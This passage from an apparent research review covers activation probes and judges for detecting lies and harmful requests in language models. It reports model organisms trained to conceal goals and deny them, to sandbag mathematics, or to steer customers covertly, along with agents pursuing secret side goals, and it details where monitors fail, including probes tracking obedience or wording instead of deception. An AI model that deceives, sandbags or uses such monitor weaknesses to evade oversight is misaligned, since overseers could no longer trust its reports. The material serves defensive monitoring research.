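| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Chooses a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

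The probes trained on the same dataset show that the activations usually contain a signal that separates lies from honest replies, though that signal may not represent deception.

Some labels in the third dataset may be wrong, because a correct reply can be labeled a lie when the official answer is wrong. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the Llama replies, and its output contradicted the official answer for 34% of the replies labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled honest.

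In the last row, the probe tends to score lies lower than honest replies. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a denial of dangerous knowledge in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication, but the wording of the replies offers a simpler explanation. On Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of 139 lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of 2,000 honest replies. A rule that calls every denial a lie therefore has an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. A probe that happens to score "I do not know" lower than "I know" will come out inverted on this dataset, whether or not it detects lying.

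The result also depends heavily on the layer. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on Llama with the same instruction pairs, and the AUROC on these denials was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Even the layer 40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

To remove the effect of wording, the test included only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. The questions still differed, and that alone can partly separate the two groups. A few of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.733 or more, so the test used this as the level to beat.

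They then built a knowledge direction without using any lies. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places, and followed each set with the same denials. The direction is the difference between the average activations after the two sets of questions. On the identical replies, its AUROC was 0.793 for Llama, about the same as that of an ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs. For Mistral, the knowledge direction reached 0.840 against a level of 0.755, and for Qwen it barely beat chance variation (0.602 against 0.584). It failed on Gemma, although that test had only 34 lies.

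This is modest evidence that some models' activations reveal whether a denial is honest. A judge could also guess from the question whether a model is likely to know the answer, so showing that activations have an advantage would require testing a judge on the same replies.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not improve detection. Moustafa and colleagues compared SAE latents with raw activations from the same layer of Gemma-2-27B, and the AUROCs averaged over all their probes differed by no more than 0.04 on any dataset. The latents did slightly better on false self-descriptions and slightly worse on both kinds of denial.

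### Obedience mistaken for honesty

Von Klinski and colleagues found that many earlier probes tracked whether a reply complied with instructions. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, each of which answered the same questions once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a medieval physician or a conspiracy theorist. A probe can succeed on this test by detecting the character's system prompt, since every false answer follows one. In a harder version, both the true and the false answer follow the character's prompt.

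They also built a test in which the correct answer disobeys an instruction. It asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, for example, and compares the replies "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for some of the probes:

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's instruction pairs | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
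| Goldowsky-Dill's role-play scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cooney's follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Simple facts and their negations | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own remedy. They added questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so the true answer is both disobedient and improbable. Obedience and probability then predict the label less well, and the probe has to rely on other signals.

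Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because the training data addresses exactly that cue. The improvement with the characters is better evidence, because they were not in the training data. But cues that nobody has thought of may remain. On Gemma 4 31B, Cooney's follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on the disobedience test and two similar tests, but its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

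### Choosing what the probe looks for

Natarajan and colleagues propose training probes for particular kinds of deception instead of a universal detector. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and pooling rules. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and partial truths.

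Choosing the single pair that did best on a small validation sample raised the average AUROC over the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, and AUROC on the difficult MASK dataset rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

The 0.797 figure is an upper bound because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winning probe by its score on the test data. With 16 or more candidates, some of the gain comes from luck. When they picked the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real.

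A developer would have to choose the pair in advance. On synthetic data with known kinds of deception, the matching probe beat the default one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8. Several of the specialised probes also gave very similar scores, which suggests they detect much the same thing.

Yoo and Skapars keep one training set but limit the directions that a probe can use. They find the top 100 principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on role-playing scenarios, which are the directions along which the activations vary most. A probe trained on a new dataset does well within these 100 directions, so the problem is to identify the components that will transfer from the role-playing data alone.

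For each component, Yoo and Skapars collect the eight examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. A language model describes how the two groups differ and rates, from 1 to 10, how well that contrast is likely to generalise. They keep the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs and train an ordinary logistic regression on only those.

This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. A search that used labels from the new datasets to choose components reached 0.929 and 0.832, so the descriptions recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. A third dataset had little room for improvement.

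Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not help, which supports the explanation that the probe relied on features specific to the role-playing scenarios. The method that did help resembles pruning SAE latents by their descriptions. It helped more than that pruning did, but the evidence comes from one model and one training set.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) has a model play honest and deceptive characters, finds the main directions in which their activations differ, and trains probes on only those directions. Restricting the probes this way improved transfer for most pairs of datasets.

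The benefit did not carry over directly to a larger model. When Al Zami and colleagues tried such a probe on Llama-3.3-70B, its average AUROC on new datasets was 0.639, compared with 0.732 for a probe on the full activations. They did better without a probe, using the difference between the average deceptive and honest character as the direction. With added characters who deny or admit knowledge, this method reached 0.916. It failed on Qwen2.5-72B, scoring 0.453 against 0.559 for the full-activation probe. On Llama, its advantage also disappeared when the full-activation probe was trained on several datasets together and the denials of dangerous knowledge were left out.

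### Text the model did not write

Another weakness of the instruction pairs is that the model did not write the replies. Researchers call such data off-policy, and data the studied model generated on-policy. When a model processes a reply it would never have given, its activations may reflect how unexpected the words are, and may lack the computation that leads it to lie. Al Zami and colleagues cite *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2026) as evidence that training on off-policy data harms probes.

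Al Zami and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. They trained one probe on scripted pairs and another on 3,285 of Llama's own lies and honest answers, using the same layer for both. The second probe's average AUROC on five Liars' Bench datasets was 0.100 higher. The training sets also differed in prompts and topics, so who wrote the text may explain only part of the gain.

Off-policy data can still work if it is varied enough. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, almost all written by people or by models other than the ones they tested. The lies range from wrong answers to false reports about what a tool did. Moustafa and colleagues had found no benefit from mixing three kinds of lie, but they used only 1,000 examples. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments, performance on a new task was still improving at about 153,000 examples.

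That task was to catch AI agents that secretly pursue a second goal while doing their assigned work. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". Their probes included linear ones and a small transformer that combined activations from many tokens and six layers. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best judge that read only the agent's actions had 0.977. On a second set, BashArena, the AUROCs were 0.980 and 0.976.

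The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a judge based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The judge did not see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the activations could reflect the instruction to pursue the secret goal. But a probe that responded only to that instruction would have raised false alarms on the steps before the agent began its secret task, which counted as negatives.

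### Lies that come from training

A deployed model that conceals a goal would probably have acquired that goal in training, not from a prompt. To imitate this, researchers build model organisms, which are models trained to have some hidden behaviour. Cooney and colleagues argue that many existing model organisms may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat the sentence without representing it as false.

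They therefore trained 13 new models that reason openly about their secret but deny it in their answers. One model uses the user's gender to choose the right word endings in French, yet denies having any information about it. Another deliberately makes mistakes in mathematics, but only in English.

The probe trained on Goldowsky-Dill's instruction pairs had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on instructed lies and 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so much of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer fit. The balanced accuracy of a probe trained on the answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65, and that of the unrelated-questions method fell to 0.50. The judge reached 0.82, but it could read the models' reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues had kept only replies in which that reasoning revealed the secret.

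Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these model organisms and one of their own, with the reasoning removed. Their transformer probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. Its lowest AUROC was 0.63, on the model that underperforms in mathematics, perhaps because that model does not recognise its own habit without an example. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included one.

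Here, too, a simpler method did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the log-probabilities of the admission and the denial. This form of self-report had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The models nearly always denied their goals in words, but comparing the log-probabilities still revealed most of them.

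A lie probe's results may depend on what the model believes at a given moment. Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model organism steers business customers towards a fictional company when they want to rent computer chips, but behaves normally with users on the free plan. It denies this goal to both groups. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to a free user. If so, the probe was right not to flag those denials as lies, but anyone relying on it in those conversations would have missed the model's dangerous goal.

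None of these model organisms had been trained to evade a probe, and such training can make probes miss deception they would otherwise detect.

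## Detecting harmful and high-stakes requests: probes against text classifiers

A harmful request, unlike some lies, can usually be recognised from its text alone, so the main advantage a probe can offer is similar accuracy with much less compute. Published results for probes on unfamiliar requests range from almost complete failure to scores close to those of large judge models.

### Probes that failed on other harmful datasets

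Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the worst results, in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, with at most 500 examples from each source. They then tested the probes on two other collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and on a harmless one, Dolly. The table gives accuracies in percent for the weakest probe, another on the same model, and the strongest:

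| Model | Harmful training data | Same sources | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 30.5 | 43.4 | 84.0 |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the same as recall at the old threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of these requests, but the study reports no AUROC to show how well the probes still rank them above harmless ones. The first probe in the table already flags 5.4% of the harmless Dolly requests, and lowering its threshold could only add false alarms.

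The probes may have learned whether a request is phrased as a question or a command. The harmful training collections are mostly questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly commands. A probe that separated questions from commands would do well on its training sources but classify most of HarmBench as harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested for such cues by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests called 63% to 92% of these harmless versions harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes called 83% to 100% of them harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

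Three of the models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a request was harmful, answering correctly for at least 96.5% of requests in each of AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. The models could therefore recognise the harmful requests that the probes missed. Wang and colleagues do not report how well the models judged the altered requests or the questions with alarming words, which would have been a harder test.

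### What the word-count comparison shows

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how likely a text is to be harmful from how often its words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless training examples. On held-out examples from the training sources, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore do well on this test using vocabulary alone, so a probe's 99% accuracy is weak evidence that it detects harm.

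Two classifiers can be equally accurate while using different features, so the comparison does not show that the probes rely on vocabulary. Testing both on data from a different distribution could reveal such a difference, but Wang and colleagues tested the word-count classifiers only in-distribution. For high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on the same synthetic examples as their probe and tested both on outside datasets. The word-count classifier did much worse, so the probe had learned something that transferred better than word counts.

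Wang and colleagues took each class from a single source, so any difference between the two sources predicted the label. Even probes on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 94% to 98% in-distribution accuracy. But Google DeepMind's linear probe for harmful requests scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts after the researchers had removed formatting differences between the classes. The failures in *False Sense of Security* are strong evidence against training on one pair of datasets and trusting a held-out split, but weaker evidence against probes in general.

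### Adding an instruction to classify

David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, try to improve such probes in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They use 13 collections of jailbreaks, injected instructions and ordinary chat, and test on each collection after training on the others. They add a short instruction to the user's message, telling the model to start its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe uses the activation at the instruction's last token.

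This is a variant of Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing that avoids a second pass over the conversation. The system reuses the model's stored computation for the message, runs the 29 extra tokens, and discards them before the model replies, so the instruction does not affect the reply.

To find out what makes the instruction work, David and Fomin replaced it with other texts of similar length. They calculated an AUROC for each of the nine collections with malicious examples, always ranking them against the same pool of harmless ones. The table gives the average change from using no added text, in hundredths of AUROC:

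| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Read the message carefully" (in substance) | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Classify as A or B, with no definition | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |

The malicious-or-benign instruction helped in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and collection. Asking for an undefined class worked about as well, so most of the gain does not come from mentioning malice, though naming the real classes improved recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The gains carried over to probes that pool many tokens, although the best wording varied by probe type.

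The instruction helped most where the original probe was weak. On HarmBench, for example, it raised the Llama probe's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91. Even 0.81 suggests a much better probe than Wang and colleagues' probes, which caught at most 30.5% of HarmBench. The more varied training data probably helped, but it is unclear how much, because AUROC and recall at a fixed threshold aren't directly comparable. David and Fomin's main experiments compare probes only with other probes, so they don't show whether the improved probes match a judge.

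### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes transferred much better. A conversation counts as high-stakes if what the model says or does could have substantial real-world consequences, as medical or investment advice might. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages, varying the topic, tone, length and type of user. The six test datasets contain chats with assistants, tool use, medical notes, doctor–patient dialogues, mental-health posts and hostile prompts in several languages. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues dropped the ambiguous cases, which makes the test easier than classifying real traffic.

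Averaged over the six datasets, the probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.916, and the same model prompted as a judge had 0.929. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was slightly ahead, at 0.887 against 0.877. However, the paper elsewhere gives judge AUROCs of 0.970 for the 70B model and 0.916 for the 8B model on the same six datasets, which would put the judge ahead at both sizes, by 0.054 and 0.029. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best judge caught 55%.

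The difference in compute is far larger. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 entries, and the attention probe needs two operations per entry, or 16,384 per token. A judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token, roughly a million times as many, and one with 70 billion needs about 8.5 million times as many. This comparison assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user. Running it only to obtain activations for the probe would take as much compute as running the 70-billion-parameter judge.

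McKenzie and colleagues used labelled examples from four of the six test datasets to choose each judge's prompt from four candidates and to choose the pooling rule for their main probe. The other two datasets were mental-health posts and multilingual hostile prompts. The probes did worse than nearly every text-based method on the mental-health posts, for reasons McKenzie and colleagues could not identify. On the hostile prompts, the probes beat every method except the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

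The labels may favour the probe because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. A probe could learn what GPT-4o in particular considers high-stakes, while a judge had only a short instruction. McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that people mostly agreed with the labels. Agreement was lower on some datasets, including the hostile prompts, where the two best methods both used Llama-3.3-70B.

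Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting raised the probe's AUROC significantly, and with more examples the probe overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same extra examples, so it is unclear whether probes benefit more than text classifiers do. Their probe still reacted to single words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when they removed the word "emergency".

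### Text classifiers of several sizes

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how large a text classifier a probe can replace. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, they trained probes on a large Claude 3 model to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They also fine-tuned text classifiers from the same model family that cost about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much to run as the large model. All methods were trained on the same roughly 70,000 synthetic prompts, so differences in training data don't skew the comparison.

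Some of the harmful test prompts were disguised in ways absent from the training data, and 2,500 were written by people attacking other classifiers. Because a deployed classifier must raise few false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues measured the area under the curve only between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%. They spaced these rates logarithmically, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

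A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest text classifier. The same kind of probe did much better when Cunningham and colleagues scored each token separately, took a running average of the scores, and used its highest value:

running averageₜ = ½ scoreₜ + ½ running averageₜ₋₁

Each new token counts for half of the average, so a short harmful passage can raise the average even in a long prompt. This probe performed between the 2% and 9% classifiers, with almost no extra compute. Another probe, which read the activation after an added question about biological harm, did about as well but used more compute.

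Retraining only the large model's last layer worked better still. This matched the 25% classifier for an estimated 4% of the large model's compute. (Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret, so the cost estimates for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative.)

The classifiers with a few retrained layers had much higher losses on the training distribution than fully trained models that did equally well on the test set, so a comparison on the training distribution would have underrated them. Cunningham and colleagues think that starting from a larger model improved generalisation, and add that the small text classifiers might have done better with more training. The result also resembles the finding that changing fewer features can help image models on new data, but the experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of model size.

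### From short prompts to very long ones

Kramár and colleagues found that how a probe combines tokens matters even more when prompts are very long. They trained their cyberattack probes and set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. In these tests, harmful requests appeared at the beginning of the surrounding code, at the end, or before the last block.

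Averaging fails because the code has far more tokens than the request. A learned weighting helps, but it also fails once the input is long enough. If an attention probe gives one revealing token 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, that token has 3,000/8,000, or 38%, of the total weight among 5,000 ordinary tokens, but only 0.3% among 900,000.

Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of a stray high score, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 5,000 tokens has a 0.5% chance of triggering a false alarm. At 900,000 tokens, the chance is 59%.

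The most successful designs respond to short passages but are less sensitive to single tokens. One of them, the rolling-window attention probe, takes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest average. Another came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The table also includes MultiMax, which adds up the highest token scores from several learned directions. The last column is a weighted error over all the test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most:

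| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
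| Judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The running average, which had worked well for Cunningham and colleagues, raised too many false alarms here. The ordinary attention probe failed on long prompts. It was among the best designs on a dozen datasets without this shift, so a developer comparing designs on short prompts could easily have chosen it. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for so many tokens do not fit in the accelerators' memory. The weakest judge also did poorly on long prompts, missing more than half of the attacks.

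Even with a better pooling rule, the probe did worse than Flash under some kinds of shift. When harmful intent emerged over several turns, the rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks and Flash missed 14%. The probe's training data contained only 41 such attacks, which may explain part of the gap. On prompts disguised with known jailbreak techniques, the probe missed 2% and Flash missed 9%. On another set of disguised attacks, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

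### Pairing a probe with a judge

A probe need not replace a judge if it can reduce how often the judge has to run. Cunningham and colleagues use the probe to clear prompts that look harmless and send the rest to a more expensive classifier. If harmful prompts are rare, the average cost is

cost = probe cost + *f* × classifier cost

where *f* is the share of harmless prompts that the probe fails to clear. With a probe that costs 0.1% of the main model's compute, a classifier that costs as much as the main model, and *f* = 5%, the total is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%. In their experiments, this arrangement cut the cost of the strongest classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

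The probe and classifier together sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, because the two methods made different mistakes. The probe screens prompts first, and the classifier receives only those the probe doesn't clear. Suppose the probe clears 90% of harmless prompts and 1% of harmful ones, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. If their errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, while recall falls by about 1%. The drawback is that the classifier can't catch harmful prompts the probe has cleared.

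Kramár and colleagues use the probe to clear prompts with very low scores and flag those with very high scores, and they send the rest to a judge. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. Another combination had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These results are tentative because the error bars overlap and the researchers found the best combinations by trying thresholds on the test data.

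McKenzie and colleagues likewise sent the judge the conversations with middling probe scores, then averaged the two scores. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well judging only 40% of conversations in combination with the probe as it did judging all of them without it. Weak text classifiers improved the probe's results even when they performed worse than the probe on their own. But no combination beat the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, so adding a probe to the strongest classifier only saved compute.

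Some developers now combine probes with text classifiers. Anthropic reports that its first safety classifiers increased compute costs by 23.7%, while the two-stage system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* adds about 1% and refuses fewer harmless requests. The two systems differ in several ways, so the saving can't be attributed to the probe alone.

### When the monitored model changes

Updating the main model doesn't affect a separate text classifier but can weaken a probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* measures the effect on frozen probes for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes cover harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information, and unsafe prompts mixed with safe ones that resemble them.

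Quantization did little harm to the probes. Median AUROC fell by at most 0.006 for each type of quantization, and only 1.9% of probes lost 0.05 or more. Fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the median by 0.037, and 43% of probes lost at least 0.05. Applying LoRA to a quantized model gave the worst results, with 54% of probes losing at least 0.05.

Across all updates, 36% of the probes for harmful requests lost at least 0.05 AUROC, as did 21% of those for high-stakes requests. The high-stakes examples came from simple templates, so the 21% figure may not apply to real conversations. For both tasks, the median loss of recall at a 1% false-positive rate was at least 10 percentage points, although the median AUROC fell by less than 0.025.

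New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present, but along a different direction. Relabeling was often unnecessary. In a smaller set of tests, realigning the new activations with the old ones, without using labels, repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A developer would still need to check a probe after each round of fine-tuning, and the usual comparisons of running compute don't include that work.

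### Thresholds that no longer fit

A probe with a high AUROC can still classify poorly at a fixed threshold. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues systematically underestimated the stakes on the outside datasets, so a threshold that worked on the synthetic data could miss many high-stakes cases. Most of the judges and fine-tuned classifiers also had poorly calibrated scores.

Gao sets thresholds from separate harmless examples and requires 95% confidence that the false-positive rate will stay within a chosen limit. The least demanding way to do this is to put the threshold at the highest score among *m* harmless examples. If the true false-positive rate at that threshold were above α, the chance that all *m* examples fell at or below it would be less than (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring this to be at most 5% gives

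*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

A limit of 5% therefore requires at least 59 harmless examples, a limit of 1% at least 299, and a limit of 0.1% at least 2,995. One of Gao's tests, on web-browsing agents, had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for even a 10% limit.

On the high-stakes benchmark of McKenzie and colleagues, Gao had 69 harmless examples for this purpose. The table compares a text classifier based on words, a probe, and a combination of the two:

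| Method | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| Activations | 0.945 | 50% | 65% |
| Both | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |

The AUROCs are close, but recall at the 5% false-positive limit differs by up to 26 percentage points. The small number of harmless examples forced a cautious threshold, which caused some of the missed cases. The combined method wrongly flagged only 0.7% of harmless inputs, well below the limit. The word-based classifier did much better relative to the probe than in McKenzie and colleagues' comparison. Gao groups the inputs by medical specialty, which suggests they all come from the benchmark's medical notes. Vocabulary may be more informative there than across six datasets.

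Using more examples to set a threshold does not help if they differ from the data the threshold will be applied to. In another test, Gao predicted whether an AI agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The label is the agent's later behaviour, which is harder to read from the text than whether a request is harmful. The agent tried each case ten times, and a case counted as a false alarm if any attempt that turned out safe had been flagged. Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. On new user tasks, the rate was 18.7% for the probe and 20.0% for a text-only method that included forecasts by a larger language model.

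## Whether a model's own activations add to what its text shows

A probe can succeed because the activations reveal something about the particular model, such as whether it has recalled a fact. It can also succeed because the activations summarise the text better than word counts or a small classifier would. If only the second explanation applies, another model's activations should work just as well, and so should those from a fresh run of the same model on a copy of the text. Researchers have tried both substitutions.

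### Predicting one model's mistakes from another model

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Suppose the model is Llama-3.1-8B. One probe, the self-probe, uses Llama's activation at the last token of the question. The outside probes use the activations of other networks that process the same question, such as Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-7B, but their labels still record whether Llama answered correctly. The researchers then compute

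premium gap = AUROC of the self-probe − AUROC of the best outside probe

and average it over layers. On the full test sets, the gap was close to zero. It reached about 0.02 for Gemma on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' correctness. Gemma may simply represent questions better.

Outside probes can do well even if each model has private information about what it knows, because models tend to fail on the same questions. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Suppose that, of 100 questions, models A and B both answer 50 correctly and both fail on 30, only A succeeds on 10, and only B succeeds on the other 10. A probe that perfectly detects whether B will succeed, and detects nothing specific to A, is right about A on the 80 questions where the models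 agree and wrong on the 20 where they disagree. Its AUROC for A's correctness is 0.79.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes again on only the questions where two models disagree. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because an outside probe could then have learned to predict its own model's result and reverse it. The table gives the premium gaps on these disagreements. It includes a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a model to predict and as a source of outside activations:

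| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 | 0.000 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 | +0.022 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| MATH | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 | −0.009 |

Nine of the twelve gaps on factual questions are statistically significant. On GSM1K, a second mathematical dataset, the outside probes did better than the self-probes at most layers, though each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 of the dataset's questions.

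The difference between facts and mathematics makes sense, because whether a model remembers an actor's name depends on what it retained from training, whereas the difficulty of a calculation is largely visible in the problem. The results by layer also fit this explanation. On factual questions, the gap was near zero in the early layers, became positive around layers 10 to 15 and then grew, as it would if the models were retrieving facts over successive layers.

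The self-probes were still of little use on the disagreements. The percentages that Ashuach and colleagues report alongside the gaps imply AUROCs of only about 0.49 to 0.57 on factual disagreements, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 on all factual questions. The gaps may also come partly from outside probes that do worse than guessing, as in the example with models A and B. The gaps are evidence that activations contain something specific to each model. But a developer has to monitor all questions, including those on which models agree, and the self-probes gained at most about 0.02 on the full set.

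Much of what the probes detected was familiarity with the topic. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with "This text discusses" followed by the question's names and nouns, then trained self-probes on the activations for that sentence. These probes kept about 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and MATH, and 54% on Mintaka. On GSM1K they did no better than guessing, since it is hard to tell how difficult a sum is from words like "savings account".

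The study tested each of these probes on the dataset it was trained on, so it does not show whether a self-probe would keep its small advantage on new data, to which correctness probes often transfer poorly.

### Correctness and the model's own opinion

Activations can also contain model-specific information that an observer could get by asking the model. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested whether correctness probes detect that an answer is right or that the model believes it is right.

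Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each, and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Lu counted a judgement only if the model gave one side a probability of at least 70%. The probes used the activation at the end of the answer, before Lu asked the model to judge it.

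A probe for correctness could help most on correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses, because asking the model gives the wrong verdict on all of them. Lu trained difference-of-means probes on correctness labels alone, using either mathematics problems or questions about film actors, and tested each probe on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to score the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones, with an AUROC for correctness between 0.13 and 0.43.

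The explanation is the same as for truth probes on negated statements. When correctness and the model's judgement agree in the training data, a difference-of-means probe learns the sum of two directions, one for correctness and one for the judgement. If the judgement direction is longer, the probe's output matches the model's judgement when the two conflict.

Lu then estimated a separate direction for each label by comparing answers that differ in one label but not the other. On the conflicting cases from the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's opinion with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction was inverted, with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44. The same pattern held on multiple-choice questions from two further datasets. The inversion may be because the judgement labels are only yes or no. If models endorse correct answers more confidently than wrong ones, the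 correctness direction will still contain some of that confidence.

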